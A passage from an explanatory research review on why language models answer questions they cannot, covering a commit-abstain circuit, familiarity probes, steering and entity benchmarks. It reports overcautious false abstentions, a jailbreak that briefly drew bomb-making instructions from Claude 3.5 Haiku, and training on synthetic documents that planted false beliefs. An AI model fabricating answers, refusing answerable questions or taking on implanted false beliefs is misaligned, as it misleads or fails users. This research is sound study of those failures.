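Che and Li found evidence that, in other models, recognition affects refusal by several routes. They used questions about unknown entities and a direction that separates known from unknown entities. At an early layer, they set the name's value along this direction to the average for known entities, which reduced refusals. They then left that change in place and restored the original value along a similar direction at a later layer. This would have reversed the whole effect if all of it passed through that later point, but it reversed only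 26% in Llama 3.1 8B and 9% in Gemma 2 2B. A diagram with a few groups of features could easily leave out the remaining routes.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Anthropic says understanding one graph takes a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. The study therefore shows that the misfire happens, but it can't show what share of fabrications about people it explains.

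### Measuring the choice between answering and abstaining

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) offers a different explanation for why models answer when they shouldn't. It covers ten open chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families: Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4.

Before a model produces a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Nguyen and colleagues picked out 17 tokens that typically open an admission of ignorance, such as "Unfortunately", "Sorry", "Unable" and "I", and counted all other tokens as the start of an answer. They define the commit-abstain margin for a question $x$ as

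$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x)$$

where $z_{c^*}$ is the highest score among the answering tokens and $z_{a^*}$ is the highest among the abstaining ones. If the margin is positive, the model prefers to answer. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25. A difference of that size makes the best answering token about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining one ($e^{3.25} \approx 26$).

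The sign of the margin, which is based on a single token, matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions began like an answer and then became a refusal. Anthropic's work on a different kind of refusal suggests why this is rare. When a trick question led Claude 3.5 Haiku to begin giving bomb-making instructions, features that promote grammar and consistency kept it going, and it refused only after completing a sentence.

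The questions came from three benchmarks, 1,000 from each. KUQ contains questions that nobody can answer definitively, such as whether simple tools and data sharing could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. In SQuAD 2.0, the model reads a passage that may not contain the answer. In MuSiQue, it has to combine information from several documents, one of which may be missing.

The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, ranging from 0.64 to 0.91 across models and benchmarks. But it was positive, which favored answering, for 27% of the unanswerable questions. This share ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

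Nguyen and colleagues call this "unsupported commitment" and regard it as a failure of control, in which the model has information indicating that it shouldn't answer but answers anyway. The AUROC only partly supports that reading, because it shows only that the margin tends to be lower for unanswerable questions overall. The 27% could still be mostly questions where the model had no sign of a problem.

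### Finding the components involved

The residual stream is a running total, so the margin can also be split into the contributions of individual components:

$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x)$$

Here $v_k(x)$ is the contribution of attention head or MLP sublayer $k$, and $\kappa(x)$ collects the remaining terms. A contribution of +0.8 raises the margin by 0.8, towards answering, and one of −0.8 lowers it by the same amount.

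To find out which components matter, Nguyen and colleagues shortlisted about 80 per model and attached a gate to each. A gate is a number between 0, which removes the component's output, and 1, which leaves it unchanged. They froze the model and trained only the gates, aiming for a high margin on answerable questions and a low one on unanswerable questions. Starting from those trained values, they trained the gates twice more, once with added pressure to open them all and once with added pressure to close them all. Gates on components that make little difference open in the first case and close in the second, while gates on components that matter move less.

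| Gate under pressure to open | Gate under pressure to close | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Stays open | Commitment-promoting |
| Stays closed | Closed | Abstention-promoting |
| Open | Closed | Not in the circuit |

The researchers repeated this from ten random starting points and kept a component only if it had the same role in at least eight of them. The resulting Commit-Abstain Circuit contains a median of 5.2% of a model's components, ranging from 2.0% in Gemma 3 12B to 11.8% in Gemma 3 4B. About a quarter of these components are MLP sublayers and the rest are attention heads. The circuit alone reproduces the sign of the margin in 88% of cases.

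### Doubt that comes late

Commitment-promoting components tend to come earlier than abstention-promoting ones, and they outnumber them over the first 60% of layers in all ten models. Llama 3.2 3B has no abstention-promoting components in those layers, while in Gemma 3 12B the ratio is only 1.4 to 1.

On unanswerable questions that the model declines, the contributions push towards answering through the first 80% of layers, then turn sharply towards abstaining. On unanswerable questions that the model answers, the push towards answering keeps growing until about 90% of the way through the layers, and the late reversal is too small to change the outcome. Kazei has a compatible result for Qwen3-1.7B, where a probe that predicts whether the model is about to refuse or to answer wrongly becomes more accurate with depth and does best at the last layer.

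To test whether the late signals are also weak, Nguyen and colleagues amplified the components. Tripling the output of the abstention-promoting components lowered wrongly attempted answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of the unanswerable test questions, but raised false abstentions from 32% to 41.5%. At ten times the normal output and beyond, the rate of wrongly attempted answers rose back to about 26%. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components tenfold cut false abstentions from 32% to about 6%. They conclude that the signals for abstaining can correct a decision but are often too weak to overturn it.

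The labels can mislead because they depend on whether a component adds more to the margin on answerable or on unanswerable questions, not directly on whether it pushes towards answering or abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a component that adds 0.3 on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It counts as abstention-promoting even though it pushes towards answering in both cases.

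Removing components also gave mixed results. Without the abstention-promoting components, models switched from abstaining to answering on an average of 17.1% of questions and the other way on 7.8%, but four of the ten models switched more often towards abstaining. Removing the commitment-promoting components also made models answer more often, with 31.7% of questions switching to answering and 3.4% to abstaining. Those components evidently carry much of the information that separates the two kinds of question. On average, models show an early push to answer followed by a weak correction, but individual models can behave quite differently.

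### A policy that reads the components

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to estimate the probability that a question is answerable. Its inputs are the contributions of the 16 to 64 components in a model's circuit, plus summary figures such as their mean. The system abstains if the estimated probability is below a set threshold.

The policy made the right choice in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, a gain of 12.2 points. False abstentions fell from 32% to 12.7% of answerable questions. A network trained on the same number of components from outside the circuit did no better than the margin, so the gain depends on which components the policy uses. A simple linear classifier on the circuit's components was enough to gain 10.6 points. On two benchmarks not used in training, the policy's gain over the margin averaged 6.9 points.

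The policy does less to prevent answers to unanswerable questions, the error that matters more for fabrications. Half of the test questions are unanswerable, so the figures for accuracy and false abstentions imply that this error fell only from about 30% to about 25%. Most of the overall improvement came from questions that the models had wrongly declined. A stricter threshold would prevent more fabrications but bring back some false abstentions. The small reduction also suggests that on many unanswerable questions the components carry no clear sign of doubt that the policy could use.

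### Whether both explanations can hold

In Lindsey and colleagues' account, a recognition signal wrongly activates and switches off a refusal already under way. In Nguyen and colleagues' account, the model builds up a preference for answering, and doubt arises too late and too weakly to reverse it. The two accounts look incompatible because they differ on whether the model starts from refusal or from answering.

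Differences between the models may explain part of this, because whether a model answers or declines by default depends on its training. Kazei points out that Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, whereas the report on Qwen3 describes no such stage. Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku did so with Batkin when the chat formatting was missing.

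The methods also differ in what they can detect. Nguyen and colleagues look for components that contribute differently to answerable and unanswerable questions. A component that promoted refusal equally in every chat would show no such difference, so their method would leave it out of the circuit. The method could therefore miss a constant default towards refusal like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

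Both explanations can hold, even for a single reply. Recognition happens at the name, in the early and middle layers, and it weakens the "can't answer" features. If it weakens them wrongly, the signal for abstaining would be weaker in the late layers, so the misfire would be one cause of weak doubt. Testing this would require measuring recognition features and the commit-abstain margin in the same model on the same questions about people, which nobody appears to have done.

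Weak doubt must have other causes as well. The question about multiple sclerosis contains no unfamiliar name, so a failure to notice an unknown entity can't explain why a model answers it. Models can also detect an unfamiliar name and still answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* reports that, as early as layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, a probe separates 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", from 50 about real ones without error. Yet the model fabricates an answer about 70% of the time. The direction that separates the two kinds of question is about 83° from the one that produces refusals, so movement along the first causes little movement along the second. The angle alone doesn't determine whether a model refuses, though, because Llama 3.2 1B has a similar one (78°) and declined all the questions about invented things.

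The two causes need different remedies. If the model's internal state marks a name as unfamiliar but the model answers anyway, a detector that reads that state could intervene. If the model represents a half-familiar name as a well-known one, a detector that relies on the same recognition signal would probably make the same mistake. It would need information about the particular fact, such as whether the model can link Karpathy to any paper.

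### Newer models and questions about people

Claude 3.5 Haiku is now an old model, and nobody appears to have published a trace of the same circuit in a newer one. The closest work is Vicentino's on Qwen3.6-27B, described earlier, which found recognition features and tested them by steering and removal. Lindsey and colleagues expected more advanced models to track what they know in more sophisticated ways, so the circuit may look different today. Nguyen and colleagues used newer models and extended their method to Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B, where the policy again chose better than the margin did.

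None of the study's three main benchmarks is about people, and the study explicitly excludes wrong answers to answerable questions. That rules out the Karpathy case, because he has written papers and the question has a correct answer. It also rules out most questions about the footballer, such as one about birthplace, which have correct answers even if the model has no record of them. The closest match is a chat product that searches the web for a person and finds pages without the requested fact, since SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue also give the model text that lacks needed information. On average, the ten models preferred to answer 39% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 and 10% of those in MuSiQue.

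## Probe studies: does the signal mean real, familiar or answerable?

Suppose researchers train a probe to tell famous athletes from invented ones. The famous athletes are real, the training text mentions them often, and the model can answer questions about them. None of this is true of the invented athletes, and their names may also look less like ordinary names. The probe could score perfectly by detecting any one of these differences. To separate them, researchers need people or characters that have some of these properties but not others, such as a lower-league footballer, who is real but unfamiliar, or Harry Potter, who is familiar but not real.

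### Famous, obscure and invented Poles

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka included obscure real people like the footballer. She asked four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, to say in one sentence who or what an entity is. The test used 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four groups (athletes, cities, writers and musicians). Brzezinka took the main measurements at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

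Besides training probes, Brzezinka measured how concentrated the activity in the MLP sublayers was. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, then

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \mathrm{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

The IPR (inverse participation ratio) is 1 if a single neuron accounts for all the activity. If four neurons contribute equally, each $p_i$ is 1/4 and the IPR is 4 × 1/16 = 1/4. The idea is that recalling facts involves a few specific neurons, while an unfamiliar name leaves the activity more spread out. The measure needs no training on labelled names. However, Brzezinka chose the best layer, and the better of the IPR and a similar measure, after seeing the results. Repeating that choice with shuffled labels gave an average AUROC of about 0.65, so that is the chance level here, rather than 0.5.

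These are the AUROCs for athletes across the four models:

| Comparison | Concentration of activity | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Famous vs invented | 0.95–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Famous vs obscure | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Obscure vs invented | 0.70–0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |

In these models, obscure athletes resemble invented ones, such as Roman Lewandowicz, much more than they resemble famous ones, such as Robert Lewandowski. If the signal meant "real", the obscure athletes should resemble the famous ones instead. The scores for telling obscure athletes from invented ones (bottom row) are still above chance, so either the models hold a little information about obscure athletes or the invented names are unusual in some way.

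### Ten bands of popularity

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka replaced the two levels of fame with ten. The dataset has 240 invented names and 1,200 real Polish entities. The real entities are divided evenly into ten bands by a year's views of their Polish Wikipedia pages. Brzezinka tested twelve chat models from four families: Bielik, PLLuM (existing models trained further on Polish text), Gemma 4 and Qwen3. Gemma 4 and Qwen3 don't specialise in Polish.

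For each model, Brzezinka trained a probe to separate the three most popular bands from the invented names, and used its output as a familiarity score. Brzezinka also measured the rank correlation between this score and popularity among real entities. The correlation is 1 if a more popular entity always gets a higher score and 0 if there is no relationship. The table gives results for the largest model in each family. The last two columns come from the models' answers to questions about a subset of the entities.

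| Model | Real vs invented (AUROC) | Correlation with popularity | Wrong vs right answers (AUROC) | Refusals about real entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0% |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 44% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0% |

The probes separate real from invented names in every model family, but their scores follow popularity more closely in the models adapted to Polish. Across all twelve models, the correlation between probe score and popularity is 0.28 to 0.57 in the Bielik and PLLuM models and lower in the others. Size doesn't explain this difference, since the correlation in Qwen3 rises only from 0.08 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.11 at 14 billion. Training on Polish text seems to matter more. The correlation is 0.10 in Mistral NeMo 12B and 0.28 in the PLLuM model built on it. It is 0.19 in Llama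 3.1 8B and 0.36 in the PLLuM model built on that.

That pattern fits familiarity, because a model trained on more Polish text has had more chance to learn the difference between a star and a minor writer. The results for Gemma 4 and Qwen3 are harder to interpret. Their scores separate real names from invented ones but don't vary with popularity. We would expect this if the probes detected existence, but also if the models had seen every real name at least once or if the probes were reacting to spelling.

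Brzezinka also checked whether the score depends on the question's language by replacing the Polish "Kim jest" with "Who is" and leaving the names in Polish. Across six Bielik and Gemma 4 models, probes trained in one language and tested in the other kept 96–101% of their AUROC for famous versus invented names when the same names were used for training and testing. On new names, the Bielik probes kept 98–100%, but the Gemma 4 probes kept only 74–93%, so they may have learned something about particular names as well as a general signal. These percentages understate the loss because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. A probe that drops from 0.95 to 0.70 keeps 74% of its AUROC but loses more than half its advantage over guessing.

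Asking the questions in English did not strengthen the signal in Gemma 4, so the signal's weak link with popularity is probably not due to difficulty with Polish questions.

### Names that look invented

Invented names may be longer than real ones, split into rarer tokens, or contain unusual letter combinations, so a probe could separate the two by these features alone. In the ten-band study, Brzezinka matched invented and real names by number of tokens, which brought the AUROC from token counts alone to about 0.5. But a simple classifier given only the letters of each name still reached 0.79. The probes in the table above reach 0.86 to 0.93, so they detect something beyond spelling, but in Gemma 4 and Qwen3 they beat the letter classifier by only 0.07 to 0.09. Comparing famous with obscure people avoids the problem, since all the names are real. The near-perfect scores for that comparison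 in the Bielik models are therefore better evidence of familiarity than any result that relies on invented names.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* is more exposed to this problem. Besides the probe described earlier, which made no errors from layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B onwards, the study tried five other ways of telling invented things from real ones:

- A single attention head in layer 9 also reached an AUROC of 1.0.
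- The spread of the model's next-word predictions at layer 25 gave 0.91.
- One neuron sorted 88% of the questions correctly.
- One SAE feature was active on 88% of the invented things and none of the real ones.
- The length of the name's input vector sorted 83% correctly.

The input vector comes before the first layer, so its length can reflect only which tokens make up the name. Much of the separation was therefore available from the tokens alone, which isn't surprising for names like "Norlandia" and "Karvistan". The study also compared common with obscure real entities, and the attention head separated those with an AUROC of 0.99. That result supports the interpretation that the signal reflects familiarity, but a perfect score on names like "Norlandia" is weaker evidence than a lower score on carefully matched names.

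A better test would use people who became publicly known only after a model's training ended. They are real and have ordinary names, but the model has read little or nothing about them. If a probe groups them with invented people, it is measuring familiarity. If it groups them with famous people, it is probably responding to spelling. Brzezinka recommends this as a follow-up. The closest test so far is Ferrando and colleagues' work on newly released songs, which gave mixed results in the Gemma models.

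### Fictional and invented things

Famous fictional entities are familiar but not real, so they also help separate the two properties. Dies and colleagues compared fictional statements, such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, with statements about invented places, medicines and words. They used a program to generate invented names in which pairs of letters occurred about as often as in the real or fictional ones, and checked databases and the web for accidental matches.

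The researchers then asked 21 models to judge true statements, each first on its own and then after a list of 100 fictional or invented statements. For statements about cities, the median model no longer accepted 51–53% of those it had accepted at first when the list contained invented statements, and 27% when it contained fictional ones. For word definitions, the figures were 49–67% and 34%. When the researchers instead retrained a probe with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true, the share of true statements no longer accepted was below 8% in every case, and invented statements had the larger effect less consistently.

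The models therefore react differently to two kinds of unreal things, which a simple division into real and unreal can't explain. Familiarity is a plausible reason, but the statements also differ in whether they mention anything real. The Pacific Ocean is real, while a typical invented statement places the city of "Norminsk" in "Jamoates", and neither name means anything to the model. A list of such sentences may teach the model to expect nonsense. The study also includes no people, and its probe measures truth, not familiarity. Nobody seems to have run a familiarity probe like Brzezinka's on characters like Harry Potter, although this would be the most direct test of whether the probe's signal means "real".

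*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) examined what a model retrieves for a name. The method takes two nearly identical prompts, subtracts the model's internal state for one from its state for the other, and identifies the words that the difference makes more likely. Tuomi applied it to Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, using prompts like "Nikola Tesla, born in 1856, invented the". Phi-2 continued this prompt with "Tesla coil". For Ludvig von Vogelkirche, a made-up person, it continued just as readily with "first practical electric motor".

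The internal states differed more than the answers did. At layer 28, Tesla's side of the difference contained words like "alternating" and "electric", while Vogelkirche's contained only pieces of the name, such as "Vog" and "von". Because the two names differ in length, Tuomi repeated the test with another invented name, Halvard Kessler, and real names with the same number of tokens, and found the same pattern.

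In another example, Phi-2 gave the correct height of Mount Cook in New Zealand (3,724 metres) and a height of about 2,800 metres for the invented Mount Silverhorn. The model was almost equally uncertain about the next word in both cases. The difference between the internal states again contained relevant words for the real mountain ("volcano", "climbers") and only round numbers for the invented one.

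Tuomi finds no "hallucination flag" in Phi-2. The real names in these examples differ from the others in that the model retrieves facts about them. A familiarity probe may partly measure how much material a name brings up, which would explain why it can work without the model having any concept of existence. However, Tuomi chose the examples by hand from several hundred readings, and they include no obscure people. The method can also miss facts that are only weakly present.

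### Whether a familiar name means a correct answer

In Brzezinka's study of four Bielik models, familiarity scores did not improve as the models got better at answering, which suggests that the scores don't mean "answerable". The probe separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly in all four models. But of the 42 famous athletes, the smallest model answered correctly five times out of five about none, and the larger models did so about 2, 10 and 19. Under a more lenient standard, the counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33. The smaller models often identified the right person but added achievements that the person never had.

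Predicting which answers about famous athletes would be wrong was much harder. Brzezinka's best result was an AUROC of 0.93 in the largest model, but only nine athletes were in the "wrong" group, and results for the other models were inconsistent. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes specifically to predict wrong answers to 500 trivia questions. Across seven models with up to 7 billion parameters, the AUROCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.73. In the five largest models, the probability the model gave its own answer predicted errors better than the probe did.

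The ten-band study found a closer link in Bielik 11B, which answered correctly 6% of the time for the least popular entities and 68% for the most popular. The familiarity score also predicted errors in Bielik 11B and Qwen3 14B after Brzezinka accounted for popularity and type of entity. But the AUROC of 0.91 for Qwen3 in the table above rests on only seven entities, out of 240, that the model usually got right. The 0.41 for Gemma 4 is misleading because the language model that graded the answers usually counted a refusal as correct, and Gemma 4 mostly declined questions about unfamiliar entities.

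Brzezinka also tested the score as a gate, a rule for whether the model should answer, search for information or decline. Brzezinka ranked the questions from safest to riskiest, calculated the error rate among the answered questions at every possible cut-off, and averaged these rates. A lower average means the gate is better at picking safe questions. For Bielik 11B, the familiarity probe's average was 70%, compared with an error rate of 84% when the model answered everything. The average was 85% compared with 92% for PLLuM 12B, and 92% compared with 98% for Qwen3 14B.

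Among the gates that work before the model writes an answer, the probe was best or nearly tied for best on three of the four models. Averaged over all four, it did worse than every method that examines finished answers (80% compared with 71–77%, where lower is better). The best of those methods asks the model the same question five times and checks whether the answers agree. However, most of the advantage of examining finished answers came from Gemma 4, where refusals distort the comparison. About 90% of the answers Gemma 4 gave were wrong, and no gate helped much with those questions.

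### The most likely meaning

The probe evidence fits "familiar" best, at least for models trained on a lot of text about the entities. A detector of existence wouldn't separate famous from obscure people so easily, and a detector of answerable questions wouldn't score almost perfectly in a model that gets something wrong about every famous athlete. A low score is a useful warning about the lower-league footballer, but a high score is much less reassuring, because a name can be familiar even when the model hasn't learned the requested fact, as in the Karpathy example.

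Several explanations are still hard to separate. Popular people have more facts stored about them, so a probe that follows popularity may be measuring how often the name appeared in the training text, the number of associated facts, or both. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the score could mean that the name appeared in the training text at least once, or it could largely reflect spelling. The evidence on people comes mostly from Polish athletes, writers and musicians, and includes few private individuals, whose names often belong to several people. A probe could score a common name as familiar even if the training text never mentions that particular person.

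### Steering Gemma 4 with a familiarity direction

A model's internal signal of familiarity may be accurate and still not affect what the model does. Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 never declined in 1,600 answers each, although their internal states distinguish real from invented names. Gemma 4 12B declined in 52–64% of its answers about real people but only 3% of those about cities. Its training seems to have made it especially cautious about biographies.

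Brzezinka therefore used Gemma 4 12B to test whether familiarity can control refusals. The familiarity direction was the average internal state for famous athletes minus the average for obscure and invented ones, measured at layer 30, roughly two thirds of the way through the model. During each reply, Brzezinka changed the internal state $h$ at that layer to

$$h^{new} = h + \alpha \,\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt{3840}}\, d$$

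where $d$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and 3,840 is the number of values in $h$. Since $\sqrt{3840}$ is about 62, a strength of $\alpha = -24$ adds a vector 39% as long as the internal state itself.

At that strength, refusals about famous athletes rose from 24% to 100%. Pushing the other way, with $\alpha = 8$ or more, lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them. Random vectors of the same length never caused a refusal and often produced garbled text, so the effect depends on the direction.

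Brzezinka also built a refusal direction at layer 44 from the difference between replies where the model declined and replies where it answered. Pushing against this direction cut refusals about unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 36%. Pushing along it raised refusals by only 5–7 percentage points for unfamiliar athletes and had no effect for famous ones.

The results show that the familiarity direction can control refusals in this model, but they probably overstate how well it would work elsewhere. Brzezinka built and tested the direction on the same 42 athletes per group. Brzezinka also steered every token, including those of the reply, so Gemma 4 may have declined because the steering changed how it was writing, and not because it stopped recognising the name.

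### Good detection with poor control

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* reaches a less optimistic conclusion about Gemma 2 2B. The researchers built two directions that separate real from invented things almost perfectly. The first was the difference between the model's average internal states for questions about real things and for questions about invented ones. When they added it, the model declined less often and fabricated more. They made the second by subtracting the output-vocabulary vectors of confident openings ("The", "Paris") from those of cautious ones ("Unfortunately", "There"). Adding this direction to layers 20–25 lowered fabrications about invented things from about 70% to 40%. Refusals did not change when the researchers amplified the SAE feature up to 50 times, or when they disabled the 500 neurons that best separated the questions.

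The researchers explain this with geometry. They built a refusal direction from words like "No" and "cannot", and measured the cosine of its angle to each detection direction. A cosine of 1 means two directions coincide, and 0 means they are at right angles. The cosine with the vocabulary-based detection direction was 0.12 (the 83° angle mentioned earlier), and it was between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models from three families. The cosine with the direction based on average internal states was −0.06.

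The value of 0.12 may have more to do with the word lists than with the models. The detection direction averages five words on each side and the refusal direction four. "I" is on the cautious side of both and "The" on the opposite side of both, while "It" is on the cautious side of one and the opposite side of the other. If all word vectors were equally long and at right angles to each other, this overlap alone would give a cosine of

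$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{20} + \tfrac{1}{20} - \tfrac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{0.4}\,\sqrt{0.5}} \approx 0.11$$

Real word vectors are less regular, but because the researchers used the same lists for every model, similar cosines are not strong evidence that the models share an internal structure.

To combine detection with control, the researchers rotated the detection direction 15° towards the refusal direction:

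$$d_{rot} = \cos(15^\circ)\, d_{det} + \sin(15^\circ)\, d_{ref\perp}$$

Here $d_{ref\perp}$ is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to the detection direction, so the mixture is about 0.97 of one and 0.26 of the other. They tested the mixture on 115 new questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for things with obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for things with more plausible names, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The model wrongly abstained on only one of the 55 questions about real things.

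This is a useful improvement, but the rotation may not have caused it. The researchers did not try the unrotated direction on those 115 questions. In an earlier test with 20 questions about invented things, the model declined 17 with the unrotated direction and 18 with the rotated one.

### Why the steering results disagree

A near-right angle between the detection and refusal directions can't be the main reason steering fails. Brzezinka's familiarity direction had a cosine of −0.14 with the refusal direction in Gemma 4, yet it controlled refusals completely. Later layers can turn a change in familiarity into a refusal even if the two directions are nearly perpendicular. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* itself concludes that the cosine doesn't predict whether steering will work.

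The choice of direction probably matters more. Two detection directions in Gemma 2 2B both separate the questions almost perfectly, but they are nearly at right angles, and one reduced fabrications while the other increased them. A model can process real and invented names differently in many ways, and only some of those differences affect its reply. Brzezinka contrasted famous athletes with obscure and invented ones, which may have isolated familiarity better than a contrast between real places and Norlandia. Che and Li also found that the choice mattered when they compared an SAE feature with a broader direction in the same model.

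The choice of layers may also be part of the explanation. Brzezinka changed refusals by steering in or near the middle of a model, as did Ferrando and colleagues, so later layers could still respond to the change. The vocabulary-based direction was applied at layers 20–25 of 26, which left few later layers to respond.

The result depends on which tokens researchers steer. Che and Li lost most of the effect when they steered only the name, while Brzezinka steered every token.

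Strength mattered a lot in Che and Li's tests, but it is less likely to explain why the results for Gemma 4 and Gemma 2 conflict. The vocabulary-based direction was about 21% as long as the internal state, and Brzezinka eliminated refusals with a direction only 13% as long.

The prompts and models also differ. Brzezinka asked about people, in a model that already declines many such questions, whereas *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* asked mostly about places and things, in a model that usually answers. Steering may work best where training has already connected unfamiliar names to refusals. In the same study, steering also worked on Llama 3.2 1B, which normally declines questions about invented things. When steered toward answering, it fabricated answers to 80% of them, and its answers about real things did not get worse. That test had only 15 questions about invented things and 15 about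 real ones.

Some studies also use a stricter test of steering than others. Roy and colleagues pushed the internal state along their probes' directions at one layer and one position, and no wrong answer became correct in any of their seven models. They counted only correct answers as successes, so a refusal would have counted as a failure. Steering can make a model more cautious about the footballer, but it can't supply a birthplace the model never learned.

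To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to compare these directions in one model, on people whose names were not used to build them. They would also need to steer only the prompt, at strengths that occur naturally. Brzezinka lists prompt-only steering on new names among the experiments still needed to show that Gemma 4's own familiarity signal contributes to its refusals.

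## Tests of what models say about real, obscure and invented people

Researchers need a model's parameters to probe or steer it, and the companies behind the most widely used chat assistants keep those parameters private. Most of the evidence about these assistants therefore comes from what they write.

### Asking whether an entity is real

The most direct test is the real-or-fictional question described earlier, which gives an entity $e$ the score

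$$p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

If a model gives "real" a probability of 6% and "fictional" 2%, the score is 0.75, even though the model would most likely have produced another word.

Sutradhar and Roger averaged this score over three wordings of the question and three neutral system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message). They used two sets of 24 pairs. One set matches invented entities with real ones of the same type, such as the philosophers Anselm Thrune (invented) and Gottlob Frege (real). The other matches famous fictional entities with real ones, such as Darth Vader with Alec Guinness. They then subtracted the average score of the unreal entities from that of the real ones, which cancels out any general preference for the word "real". A result of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none.

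Qwen3-8B separated real entities from famous fictional ones almost perfectly (0.99) and from invented ones nearly as well (0.94). The separation for invented entities fell to 0.62 on average after Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 copies of the model, each on 10,000 synthetic documents that treated one false fact as true. Real entities still scored about 0.95, but the score for invented ones rose from 0.01 to 0.34. The separation fell less, to 0.84, in a single model trained on documents about roughly a thousand false facts, with the relevant fact stated before each document.

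Nutter and colleagues found larger losses when they trained chat models on documents about an AI model with an unusual habit, such as promoting itself. They compared this with "grafting", which meant training the base model on the same documents and then adding the resulting change in parameters to the chat model. The table shows the separation in percentage points.

| Model | Version | Real vs invented | Real vs famous fiction |
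|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Unmodified | 87 | 85 |
| | Chat model trained directly | 31 | 39 |
| | Grafted | 70 | 63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Unmodified | 78 | 87 |
| | Chat model trained directly | 23 | 50 |
| | Grafted | 66 | 81 |

The documents had nothing to do with Harry Potter, but direct training on them raised his score in Qwen3-14B from 1% to 55%, and grafting raised it to 25%. Training a chat model on many confidently written documents about unfamiliar names seems to make it more likely to treat other names as real. A company that keeps training its assistant on new text could cause the same problem without noticing.

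Nutter and colleagues also trained probes to recognise true statements and applied them to statements that an entity exists. The probes confirmed that direct training brought real and invented entities closer together in Qwen3-14B. However, the model's output showed invented entities becoming more believable, while the probes showed real ones becoming less believable (from 76% to 60%) and invented ones barely changing (from 45% to 50%). The output therefore does not fully show what changed inside the model.

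A false statement in the prompt affects a model less deeply than training does. When Sutradhar and Roger asked the unmodified Qwen3-8B simple questions, it presented such a statement as its own knowledge, without naming the prompt as the source, in only 9% of its answers. In a similar test, it went along with the false statement in 30% of its answers, but it usually said where the claim came from. Training on documents about 10,000 false facts raised the 9% figure to 86% for facts the model had not seen before. Sutradhar and Roger didn't measure how much a claim such as "Anselm Thrune was a real philosopher" would change the real-or-fictional score.

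We can learn little about obscure people from these results. Only seven of the 48 unreal entities in Sutradhar and Roger's sets are people or characters, and the real people are all well known, unlike the lower-league footballer.

### Asking for a description

Most users ask who a person is rather than whether the person exists. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models to write overviews of random entities from Wikidata, each about 200 words long and including three particular facts. For Robin Williams, the prompt gave the years of his birth and death and asked for his occupation, place of birth and children. The researchers told the models to say they could not answer if they didn't know the entity well enough. Each model received 1,500 questions.

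A small language model first picked out the replies in which the tested model declined to answer. A program then compared each remaining reply with the entity's Wikipedia description, by meaning and by shared words. If the two differed too much, the reply counted as a hallucination, meaning roughly that the tested model had described something else. The three facts were then checked in each reply that passed.

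Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave a matching description for 38.8% of the entities, but Llama described the wrong thing for 30.0% and Gemma for 58.7%, because Llama declined 31.2% of the questions and Gemma only 2.5%. The table adds five other models, with shares calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Declined | Matching description | Wrong description | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
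|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 39% | 30% | 44% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 39% | 59% | 60% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 56% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 46% | 4% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 83% | 7% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 89% | 11% | 11% |

A model that often declines to answer doesn't necessarily decline the right questions. GPT-oss-20B declined more than half of them, and half of the descriptions it did give were wrong. GPT-5 mini was far more reliable when it answered, but it may have declined many questions it could have answered correctly. GPT-4.1 mini, which almost never declined, described 78% of the entities correctly and 22% wrongly. If GPT-5 mini knows about as much as GPT-4.1 mini, declining prevented about 18 wrong descriptions per 100 questions, but also about 32 correct ones.

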